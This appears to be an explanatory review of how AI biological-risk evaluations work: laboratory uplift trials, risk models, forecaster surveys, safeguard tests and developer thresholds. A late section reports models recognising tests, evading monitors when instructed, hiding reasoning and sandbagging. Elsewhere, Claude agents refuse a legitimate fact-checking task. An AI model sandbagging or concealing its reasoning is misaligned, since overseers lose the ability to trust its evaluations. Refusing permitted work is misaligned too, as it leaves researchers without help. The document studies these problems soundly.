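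The Active Site trial gives each side some support. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they often needed to see how something was done. During the trial, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping, while the comparison group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

More than half of the comparison group managed to grow cells with no teacher and no AI, even though the task was supposed to depend on tacit knowledge, such as sterile technique and an eye for healthy cells. AI also seemed to help most on this task. The success rate was much lower on the DNA task, which has a large computer-based component. Judging by these two tasks, experts are not very good at predicting which skills novices can pick up alone.

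The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's case is strongest for a whole weapons programme, in which people with different skills must make many stages work together, often in secret. Active Site's participants had a ready-made, stocked laboratory and did not have to connect the tasks. The trial is better evidence about single laboratory skills, where it suggests that the need for tacit knowledge slows novices down without reliably stopping them. Anyone who relies on this need as a safeguard should want to know which skills are hard to acquire, and for whom.

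### Smaller studies in Los Alamos and the UK

A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory gives weak evidence that AI helps novices. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology attempted a harmless three-day procedure. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the AI users succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the others. After a second attempt, four of the AI users and three of the others had succeeded.

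If AI had no effect, a gap in first-attempt success at least this large in AI's favour would arise by chance about one time in four. With one success in the comparison group, the result would have been statistically significant only if all five AI users had succeeded. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups and may have hidden some of the difference between them.

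The pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw, including two problems that a benchmark score would not make obvious. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

The Los Alamos researchers recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because this makes it easier to detect a model that makes an impossible task possible. If nobody in Active Site's comparison group had finished, a significant result would have required only five completions in the AI group instead of 13. But a very hard task is a poor way to measure moderate help, because most people will fail with or without AI. The researchers also suggest dividing the procedure into segments that everyone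 attempts, even after failing an earlier one. In Active Site's trial, people had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus, so the trial could not measure how those who failed the first task would have done on the second.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, is more positive. It states that novices in the institute's internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model. The report doesn't give the number of participants or results for a comparison group, so it shows that novices with a model can succeed but not whether they succeeded because of it. A comparison group matters because more than half of the one in Active Site's study succeeded at growing cells without AI.

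The institute adds that novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in the cell-growing task but found no significant one. Neither result is strong evidence about cause and effect, because more motivated people may both use the model more and work harder at the bench, while struggling people may use it more because they need help.

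In the institute's best-known result on novices, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute confirmed in a real laboratory that some protocols written by AI were feasible. But it does not report that the non-experts carried out their own protocols, which is what Active Site tested.

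### Keeping up with newer models

All these laboratory results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Active Site's participants mostly used models that were available in June 2025, and the two newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in the last weeks of the trial. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future research.

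One of the trial's researchers writes in a post on the website of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that developers launched four new leading models while the trial was under way. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is far too short for an eight-week trial. The researcher therefore proposes running separate trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and using benchmarks in between.

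The trial cost $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of two benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). Skilled staff were scarcer than money, since four people had to work on the trial for more than a year. Recruiting for and scoring trials with experts would be even harder.

Increasing statistical power would also raise the cost. Active Site spent about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 440 people in each group would cost about $11 million, though the real figure should be lower because many of the costs are fixed. Running a trial of that size every six months would still be a major undertaking. Making the tasks somewhat easier, or giving participants more time, might be a cheaper way to get enough completions for a useful comparison.

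As with the written trials, the result may understate what a practised user could get from the same models. Participants in Active Site's AI group had only a four-hour introduction to prepare them for eight weeks of work, and 40% of them never uploaded an image, although a photograph can be the easiest way to show what has gone wrong.

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the results of repeating the trial with 2026 models. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, rising to 11% in a 2030 repeat. The forecasters did not have the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis, which gives some reason to expect a higher figure, although better advice on one task will not necessarily lead many more people to complete all three. If the 7% forecast is right, a repeat with the same number of people would be too small to distinguish that result from the 5.2% in 2025.

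## Can test results be turned into an estimate of risk?

Test results can be turned into an estimate of risk, but a result supplies only one of the numbers needed, and often not the most uncertain one. An assessor who starts from a result such as Active Site's also has to estimate how many people would try to cause harm, what they could already do, how often safeguards would stop the model from helping them, and how much harm a successful attempt would cause.

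### The general form of a risk model

Most published models multiply such estimates together. In the simplest version, the expected harm per year is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm if it does. The number of attempts is the number of people able to try, times the share of them who would.

An estimate can also account for safeguards. Suppose AI would raise the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.2% to 1% if everyone could use it freely, and safeguards block nine in ten of the people who would misuse it. The increase then shrinks from 0.8 percentage points to 0.08, and the risk is 0.28%. But this assumes that safeguards fail at random. If they fail mainly for the most capable people, the true figure will be closer to 1%.

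Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson published an influential model of this kind in 2020, in *Who Should We Fear More: Biohackers, Disgruntled Postdocs, or Bad Governments?* They treat an attack as a chain of unspecified steps, all of which the actor must complete. More powerful actors are more likely to complete each step, but there are far fewer of them. The model is theoretical and does not estimate the actual risk.

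The number of steps strongly affects which actors are the more likely source of an event. Suppose one powerful group has a 90% chance of completing each step, while 10,000 weaker actors each have a 30% chance. With ten steps, the powerful group can expect about 0.35 successes and all the weaker actors together about 0.06. With five steps, the figures are 0.59 and 24. Sandberg and Nelson similarly find that powerful actors are the more likely source when the chain of steps is long, but that this can quickly reverse as the chain gets shorter. They also find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what an actor can do. A large uplift on an easy step may therefore barely change the risk.

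### GovAI's estimate for lone attackers

Luca Righetti's 2025 report for GovAI puts numbers into such a model. It covers only epidemics caused deliberately by individuals or very small groups, so it leaves out state programmes and non-contagious agents. Righetti drew on historical cases, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and expert interviews.

The report considers a hypothetical AI system that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it increases by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can produce a virus in a laboratory. It also helps people write attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory. Righetti estimated the risk with and without such a system, assuming no new safeguards. Six subject experts and five superforecasters then reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates.

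| Estimate (median, with 90% range) | Without the AI system | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

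For one group in the report, Righetti assumes that there are about 20 million science and engineering graduates and that 1% of them, or 200,000 people, could already produce a virus. If about 3 in 100 million of those people would try in a given year, the group makes 0.006 attempts a year, or one every 170 years. If the AI system raises the able share to 11% and doubles the share of able people who would try, the group makes about one attempt every eight years, a 22-fold increase. A trial could measure the 11-fold rise in ability, but the doubling in willingness is a judgement that no test of a model can check.

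The overall risk rises only about sevenfold because biologists with PhDs already account for a large share of it without AI, and the number of them who are able doubles with AI. Righetti assumes these biologists are ten times as likely to try as the graduates.

Righetti's two ranges for the chance of an epidemic share much of their uncertainty. If potential attackers are rarer than Righetti thinks, for example, both figures should be lower. The increase due to AI is therefore less uncertain than the level of risk, and the overlap between the ranges doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

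The central estimates of deaths in the table are medians, which are easy to misread as expected deaths. For a decision based on expected harm, the mean matters more, and a small chance of very many deaths raises it. If the uncertainty around the estimate of 14,000 deaths roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about four times the median.

Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion, which the report treats as the level of "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety framework. At the same value per death, the reviewers' 6,000 additional deaths come to about $50 billion. The two sets of estimates are close by the standards of this field, but only the higher one reaches the "severe harm" level.

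The Active Site trial's results are compatible with 2025 models increasing the share of novices who finished by up to about seven percentage points, which is below the ten-point threshold in Righetti's first test. The comparison is rough because the trial's participants and tasks differed from those in the test.

History cannot validate the estimates either, because a decade without such an epidemic would be likely whether the yearly risk were 0.15% (a 98.5% chance) or 1% (a 90% chance). Righetti acknowledges that experts using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions. The report may be most useful for making each assumption visible. Readers who disagree with one can change it in an online version of the model and see how much the result changes.

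### What forecasters think

Researchers can ask experts for the final probability directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 scenarios about what language models could do and under scenarios with different safeguards.

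The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to produce a virus. The second estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The generalists gave similar answers to the capability questions.

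Most participants expected AI to match the best team only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. This might seem to imply that the experts' estimate should now be 1.5%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if a condition holds can think that condition at most 20% likely, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. The overall estimate is therefore out of date once the condition has been met.

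But a later survey suggests that forecasters did not reason this way. Parry and colleagues questioned a panel of 77 after o3's result, and its median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition was broader and also counted outbreaks that caused at least $1 trillion in damage. The panels were different, so the comparison isn't exact. One explanation is that the first panel treated a high test score as a sign of much wider abilities, and that forecasters were less impressed when the score arrived without clear evidence of those abilities. If so, experts' estimates of the risk if a model reaches a given score may be poor guides to how worried they will be when a model does reach it.

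The forecasters also disagreed a great deal. In the later survey, a quarter put the risk at 0.005% or lower and a quarter put it at 1% or higher, a 200-fold difference. The 15 people who had best predicted the Active Site results had a lower median, 0.18%, but their answers also varied widely. When the forecasters learned the trial's results and saw each other's predictions, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% and the range narrowed considerably. The narrower range is weak evidence of greater accuracy, because people who see each other's answers tend to converge whether or not the group is right.

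Parry and colleagues also asked how a stronger trial result would change the risk. For a trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. This is a much smaller rise than the sevenfold increase in GovAI's model, although AI at least doubles the novices' success rate in both cases. The difference is probably partly because the survey's definition includes laboratory accidents. If two-thirds of the 0.3% came from accidents that novices with AI would not affect, a sevenfold increase in the remaining 0.1% would only triple the total, to 0.9%.

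Both sets of figures are likely to rest on some of the same evidence and assumptions, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Righetti also co-wrote the first survey's paper, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), and used survey data in the GovAI report.

Other surveys ask only about the direction of change. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that 70% of more than 100 national security experts think AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. A respondent who expects a 10% increase and one who expects a tenfold increase could give the same answer.

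### A pass mark for uplift

An assessor could avoid estimating the number of attackers by asking only whether uplift exceeds a set threshold. Gupta and colleagues propose "threshold exceedance criteria" for this purpose. The criteria give a pass or a fail, not the probability of exceeding the threshold that their name suggests.

A gain counts as material only if it is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and is at least 10% of the scoring scale. It must also appear both when people write a plan with the model from the start and when they use the model to improve a plan they wrote without it. Separate criteria cover the quality of the model's instruction and the estimated chance that the plans would work.

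Gupta and colleagues tried this with 527 people across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields, using a pre-release model. In biology, 49 people planned with the model, 45 planned without it, and another 45 used it only to revise plans they had made without it. Experts who did not know which plans involved AI found no material uplift in biology. They did, however, rate 19% of the model's assistance as expert-level, above the 10% threshold for that criterion.

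With groups of this size, the comparison between people who planned with and without the model would reliably detect only gains of about half a standard deviation or more, even before the correction. A pass-or-fail result also doesn't show how close the model came to the threshold. Suppose two studies both estimate a gain of 6% of the scale, one with a standard error of 4 percentage points and the other with a standard error of 1. Both estimates fall short of a 10% threshold. But if each study is the only evidence, the chance that the true gain exceeds 10% is about 16% in the first case and almost zero in the second. Reporting that probability would give a decision-maker more information than a pass or fail.

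The criterion for whether plans would work has a different problem, which is that its result can depend on which experts' estimates are used. Its threshold comes from 89 past biological plots, in 23 of which (26%) someone went on to use an agent. Technical experts gave the participants' plans an average 7% chance of getting that far, while specialists in terrorism and security gave them 25%. The framework uses the lower figure. For mass casualties, the threshold was 4% and the averages were 2.6% and 19.6%, so the higher figure was almost five times the threshold. Both groups were judging the whole plan, and a disagreement this large deserves as much attention as the finding that the plans fell below the threshold.

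The 4% threshold is itself a proxy for what the study was about, attacks with at least 100 casualties. None of the 89 plots had reached that number, so the researchers used the four with at least ten. The study shows that researchers can apply the framework on a large scale, but it does not validate the experts' estimates against real outcomes, since it would be wrong to carry out the participants' plans.

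### Help as users receive it

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tries to account for safeguards by testing everything between a question and the answer the user receives, including the model developer's own refusals and any further filter that another company adds. Mahato uses "uplift" to mean a change in benchmark results, and the study had no human participants.

The method compares how often safeguards intervene on harmless and sensitive questions on matched topics. A useful safeguard should intervene often on the sensitive questions and rarely on the harmless ones. Mahato calls the difference between these two rates selectivity and splits it into the part due to the developer's refusals and the part due to the extra filter.

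Two of the six combinations of model and filter passed Mahato's main test. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. Before any filter acted, the model refused all 47 sensitive questions and 21 of the 47 harmless ones, a selectivity of about 55 percentage points. One filter left selectivity unchanged and the other reduced it by about four points. A company that measured only the final result might have credited its filter with protection that came entirely from the model.

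The two combinations were then tested on 104 new pairs of questions and were allowed to intervene on at most 20% of the harmless ones. They intervened on 30% and 40%. Claude itself refused 30% of the harmless questions, so no added filter could have met the limit.

Mahato also wanted to know whether an edited answer still contained the sensitive information, since an answer can carry a warning or lose a sentence and still be just as useful to the reader. None of the AI judges Mahato tried was reliable enough to tell. They correctly identified the direction of a change in 36% to 59% of cases, below the required 90%. The study therefore measures how often safeguards intervene but not how much help gets through, and Mahato does not claim that it shows any reduction in biological risk.

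Even a reliable version would not directly supply the safeguard factor in a risk model, because it would give a rate per question and the factor is a rate per person. Converting one to the other depends on how many answers a person needs and whether failures tend to occur together.

### Five cases from real use

Evidence of actual misuse could help estimate what tests cannot measure, especially who would attempt it. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic believes no private company had previously published such evidence about its own platform.

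The people involved were working scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its models. Two cases were about research that alters the properties of viruses, and a third was about a grant application on how viruses evade the immune system. The other two were about the computational design of toxins, in projects with largely medical aims. Several projects had links to state institutions or state funding.

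Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld names, countries and agents partly because it was uncertain about the scientists' aims. All the projects had plausible legitimate uses, such as vaccines or painkillers.

The scientists hid their activity, but this is weaker evidence of bad intent than it may seem, because anyone in a blocked region has to conceal their location to use Claude, even for harmless work. One researcher also asked to keep the identities of toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports. That request is harder to explain this way, though scientists have ordinary reasons for confidentiality too.

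Anthropic argues that sophisticated actors conceal their intent, so openly malicious requests often come from less sophisticated ones. This is reasonable, but it makes suspicion hard to disprove, because an openly harmful purpose is a warning sign and a convincing medical purpose may be a disguise. The conversations alone therefore cannot establish whether a user intends harm. Evidence from outside them, such as what a laboratory does, would be more informative.

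The cases provide even less evidence about uplift, because nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved without Claude. In one of the virus cases, Anthropic judged that the help was limited and mainly clerical, partly because its safeguards had restricted the researcher to its weakest models. In the grant case, Claude Opus 5 helped draft a complete application in about an hour. That probably saved a lot of time, but if the scientist could have written the application anyway, it did not necessarily give them a new ability. In the toxin cases, the safeguards hardly intervened, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons and these researchers were not working on known weapons.

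The most important detail for a risk model may be who the users were. GovAI's model covers lone attackers, and the largest trials studied novices, but the five cases involve trained scientists with institutional backing. The closest evidence on such users comes from Anthropic's small written trials with biologists. Anthropic interprets the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers are seeking out its models for dual-use work, not as evidence of an imminent threat.

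The cases do not show how many attempts were made, either, because Anthropic chose notable ones and could report only what it detected. It also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Counting all 35 as attempts to cause harm would greatly overstate the risk, while counting only confirmed attempts would omit any that Anthropic missed.

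Developers could estimate how many concerning projects they miss by comparing two separate detection methods. If one method finds 20 projects, another finds 15, and five appear on both lists, the second method has caught a quarter of what the first one found. If it also catches a quarter of the rest, there are about 60 projects in all, and the two methods together have found 30. The true total would be higher if both methods tend to miss the same careful users.

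## Why can careful assessments still mislead?

Nobody can check a biological risk assessment against a record of AI-enabled attacks, because no such record exists. Unlike a weather forecaster, who learns the next day whether it rained, an assessor who judges a model dangerous or safe may never learn whether that judgment was right.

This lack of ground truth affects every method described so far. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, draws on hundreds of papers to examine what biosecurity tests measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. SecureBio, whose benchmarks and evaluations have been cited by all the leading AI developers, says in its *2025 in Review* that how benchmark scores translate into changes in real-world risk is an open question. At RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks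 for Frontier AI*, describe benchmark tasks only as "theorized to be relevant" to such risks.

### Checking one proxy against another

GovAI's estimates of the yearly risk with and without AI are both so low that waiting for outcomes won't help much in choosing between them. It would take nearly 130 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by even three to one.

Researchers can instead check one indirect measure against another. Chan and colleagues cite SPIKE-Bench, which examined protein sequences generated by language models. A model's refusal rate was a poor guide to its sequences' risk scores, so a developer that looked only at refusals could have misjudged its model. The risk scores are also indirect measures.

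A more useful check would follow the same people as they answer questions, write a protocol and carry out harmless laboratory work. If the people with the best protocols also succeeded most often in the laboratory, written scores would deserve more weight. Existing trials give some reason to doubt that written scores predict laboratory success, since AI greatly improved novices' results on written tests but did not measurably improve their completion of laboratory work.

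The lack of outcomes is also a problem for sceptics. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed four early studies of language models. One had no internet-only comparison group. RAND and OpenAI found no statistically significant uplift, and Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without enough detail to judge its significance. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific was involved in three of the four studies. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models then available to the public did not meaningfully increase the risk of someone planning and carrying out an attack. They also knew of no case of misuse of a biological AI tool causing real-world harm.

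The conclusion about language models was stronger than the evidence allowed, because RAND's trial was too small to rule out a meaningful benefit. The evidence is also dated, and Anthropic's 2026 trial with biologists found a significant improvement in written protocols.

The main criticism Peppin and colleagues made of the research has held up better. They found no study that connected better access to information with the later steps towards harm, and they asked researchers to analyse the whole chain of steps. Active Site has since tested several laboratory steps, but separately and with low-risk materials. Peppin and colleagues also warned that it would be "irresponsible" to read their review as dismissing the risk.

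### Has the tester seen the model's best?

A capability test shows the minimum a model can do. A later user with more time, clearer instructions or better software may get better results from the same model. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt. A tester who tries once will probably record a failure, but someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success. That person still has to recognise the right answer, which in biology may require an experiment for each candidate.

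Developers may have less reason to try hard on tests of hazardous biology than on others. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) describes "benchmaxxing", or re-running evaluations under different conditions to get the highest score. A high coding score helps sell a model, but a high score in hazardous biology may oblige the developer to add safeguards, so the developer could benefit from putting less effort into that test. This incentive is a reason to ask for evidence of effort, but it does not show that any developer has held back.

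OpenAI runs its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort, which its *GPT-5.6 August update* describes as a way to get an upper bound. This is good practice, but the result can be an upper bound only for the set-ups OpenAI tried. Users can connect a model to other tools, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further.

The choice of model version also affects the score. SecureBio tested four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards. Their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test ranged from about 59% to 62%. That spread is as large as GPT-6.2 Astra's three-point gain over GPT-6 Astra.

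Some exercises deliberately use little elicitation. Turner quotes OpenAI's account of one in which two leading experts in pandemic science questioned a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that had no safeguards. They used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate a non-specialist adversary looking for dangerous ideas, and concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into novel threats. This is somewhat reassuring about that kind of user, but a specialist who pressed the model harder might get a different result.

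The best remedy is to test at several levels of effort and publish all the scores. If doubling the effort still raises the score, the tester has not reached the model's limit. If the score has stopped rising, readers can be more confident that it is near the limit, though an untried method might still do better.

### When a model recognises a test

Test results can also mislead if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently from how it would with an ordinary user. It might refuse a request in a safeguards test that it would otherwise answer, or deliberately do badly in a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would make the model look safer than it is.

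Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange. Anthropic said this did not undermine its judgement that the model was safe, but called it an urgent sign that test scenarios needed to be more realistic. In 2026, according to the news site Forkast, the evaluator Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The two percentages come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable.

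According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of evaluation awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz thinks it is safe to assume that later versions will always be aware of being evaluated unless OpenAI changes course. That goes further than the evidence, but it is a sensible assumption when designing a test.

Testers can only count the test awareness they detect, and much of the evidence comes from models' written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. If the next model's reasoning mentions tests less often, the model may be less aware of them or may just be leaving that awareness out of what it writes.

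OpenAI also instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors and found that the model could deliberately underperform without being detected. The result doesn't show that the model is inclined to do this, or that any model has held back on a biology test without being told to.

Mowshowitz worries that sandbagging might have contributed to GPT-6.2 Astra's slightly lower scores on some of OpenAI's biology tests. Ordinary variation and saturated tests could also explain a small fall, and the model's score on the Virology Capabilities Test rose. But the scores don't rule out modest sandbagging. A model that could score 61% but deliberately missed one in ten of the questions it could answer would score about 55%. SecureBio's World-Class Biology scores have fallen by as much from one OpenAI model to the next, with no suggestion of sandbagging.

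More realistic scenarios may help with agentic tests, but a multiple-choice exam will always look like a test. On these exams, testers can look for results that ignorance does not easily explain, such as a model failing easy questions but answering hard ones correctly. They can also check whether a little more training suddenly improves performance, which would suggest that the model already had the ability. Neither check would reliably catch a model that underperformed selectively.

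### Novices or trained people?

Researchers also disagree about whom to test. Those who favour testing novices point out that novices far outnumber specialists. Suppose a country has 300 million people without advanced training in biology and 200,000 with PhDs in it, and that one person in a million in either group would attempt mass harm. The expected number of attackers is then 300 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. The specialists would be the greater danger only if each attacker among them were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed.

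That bar is high, but it could be met. If specialists had a 90% chance of completing each step and novices had a 40% chance, specialists would be about 58 times as likely to complete five steps and more than 3,300 times as likely to complete ten. Specialists may also be more likely to try, as GovAI assumed in its model.

One reason to study trained people is that a model may help them sooner than it helps novices. They can already do much of the work, so a model may get them past their remaining obstacles long before it can guide a novice through all of it. If so, by the time a trial with novices shows a clear effect, trained people may have been benefiting for several generations of models.

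Past cases give this view some support. US investigators concluded that a senior scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory had carried out the 2001 letter attacks. The five projects that Anthropic described in 2026 also involved working scientists, though their intentions were unclear.

But trained people will not always be the first to benefit from AI. It cannot raise the success rate of someone who already succeeds every time, although it may save them time. The largest early gains may go to people with some training who lack one particular skill. There is little direct evidence either way. Anthropic's written trials suggest that biologists benefit, but as of May 2026 there appeared to be no published laboratory trial of how much AI helps trained people.

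Such a trial would be hard to run because experts are scarce and differ widely in skill. With small groups, one exceptional virologist could distort the result. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving each expert two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and comparing the results. If scores on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.8, this design would need about a tenth as many participants as one with separate groups. Half the experts should use AI first, because people improve with practice. But experts who start with AI may carry what they learned into the second task, which would make the uplift look smaller.

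Trials with novices help to estimate how many more people could become able to cause harm, while trials with trained people should give an earlier warning. The lack of laboratory trials with trained people seems the more serious gap for a developer that wants to know when to strengthen its safeguards.

### Results that arrive late

SecureBio dates the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26 June 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so its flagship models came out about ten weeks apart. Active Site's trial began in June 2025, and its results appeared roughly eight months later, in early 2026. At OpenAI's recent pace, the company would replace a model three times before a trial of that length produced results.

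An old result that shows clear uplift can still be useful, because newer models should help at least as much if they are at least as capable and no better protected. An old trial that found no clear uplift supports no similar inference. Its result may be accurate for the models tested and still be a poor guide to the ones now in use.

Tests before release are current but rushed. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI supplied updated versions partway through, so some early findings described safeguards that had since changed.

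Trials could remain useful for longer if researchers included an older model in each new trial. For example, if a 2027 trial gave some participants a 2025 model and others a 2027 model, the difference in performance between the groups would show how much the newer model added, even if the tasks were easier or the participants more skilled than in earlier trials.

### Secrecy and replication

Scientists usually gain confidence in a result when another team repeats the work. This rarely happens with biological risk assessments, partly because publishing the test could be harmful. The questions show which problems matter, and the marking scheme may supply the solutions. In the exercise with the two pandemic experts, nobody outside the testing group received the details. OpenAI explained that publishing specific findings could draw attention to harmful insights. Readers therefore have only a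 brief verdict from two people and cannot judge whether they asked the right questions.

Safeguards can also make published research harder to check. Turner gave a group of Claude agents a draft of the 2026 review and the papers it cited, then asked them to check every claim and statistic. This worked well at first, but nearly every model Turner tried ended up refusing because of the subject, so Turner finished the checking by hand.

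Secrecy also keeps test questions out of training data, so full publication would be a poor solution even if the content were harmless.

But developers also leave out details that would not help an attacker, such as the number of questions in a test. Anka Reuel, who co-wrote the sceptical 2024 review, and Mike Hardy told Fortune that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gave "barely any details" about a test of hallucination, not even the number of questions. The same omission would matter in a biology test, because a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points with 20 questions and about 4 points with 500.

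Developers could publish a test's design, sample size, scoring rules and uncertainty while keeping its content private. A second team could then rerun the test under a confidentiality agreement. Better still, that team could write new questions to the same specification to check whether the result depended on the original questions.

### Scores that don't compare

Even two figures from the same developer may not be comparable. OpenAI warns that new scores on its safety benchmarks generally can't be compared directly with those in earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. When it lists an older model alongside a new one, the older model's score may also come from a later version than the one first released. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on the health benchmark HealthBench 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the test.

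Comparisons between developers need even more care. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined eight developers and found that the most common biological evaluations were publicly described benchmarks. Results on these benchmarks are the easiest to compare, but all of the benchmarks had saturated rapidly. A developer's private tests may still distinguish between the best models, but other developers cannot run them. The most practical solution is for the same outside testers to run the same private tests on every developer's models, with similar effort and the same treatment of refusals.

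### Which way do the errors point?

Some of these errors make the risk look larger than it is, and others make it look smaller. The table gives the usual direction of each.

| Error | Apparent risk |
|---|---|
| A model finds the answer from patterns in the wording of a question | Too high |
| Assessors treat a good written plan as proof of success in the laboratory | Too high |
| Participants get a stocked laboratory and do not have to connect the tasks | Too high |
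| Testers count every refusal as a correct answer | Too high |
| Testers count every refusal as a wrong answer | Too low |
| Testers fail to draw out the model's best performance | Too low |
| The model underperforms on purpose | Too low |
| Participants have little practice with AI or little reason to try hard | Usually too low |
| A newer model has replaced the one in the trial | Usually too low |
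| Readers take a small trial without a significant result as proof of no uplift | Too low |

The errors can't be assumed to cancel out, because nobody knows how large most of them are. Which ones matter most depends on the claim. Someone who cites a high virology score as evidence of danger should explain why the skill would carry over to a laboratory. A developer that cites low scores as evidence of safety should show how hard it tried to raise them and explain why it believes the model didn't deliberately underperform.

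## How do developers decide that a threshold is crossed?

Developers use the results of tests, trials and expert exercises to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. These thresholds describe what people could do with the model in the real world. Nobody can safely test that directly, so the decision always depends partly on judgement. Anthropic and OpenAI currently treat their strongest models as able to help with known biological weapons, but not as having crossed the higher threshold for novel ones.

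### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 sets out two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind applies to its Gemini models, has a "tracked" level and a "critical" level, both of which also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

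| Threshold | Who gets help | With what | How much help counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Significant help in making or obtaining the weapon and using it |
| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Known threats | Meaningful help that enables them to create the threat |
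| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced teams | Novel weapons that could cause catastrophic harm | Enough to replace scarce, world-leading expertise |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Highly dangerous novel threats and, for a model working alone, regulated ones too | Enough for an expert to develop the threat, or for the model to complete the whole process |
| Google, tracked | Actors with low to medium resources | Any CBRN attack | Enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe harm |
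| Google, critical | Actors with low to medium resources | Any CBRN attack | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

Anthropic and OpenAI both separate help with known weapons from help with novel ones because the dangers differ. Help with known weapons would mostly increase the number of people able to carry out an attack. OpenAI associates its High threshold with more frequent terrorism of a familiar kind, and its Critical threshold with new threats that could kill millions of people and against which society has few defences.

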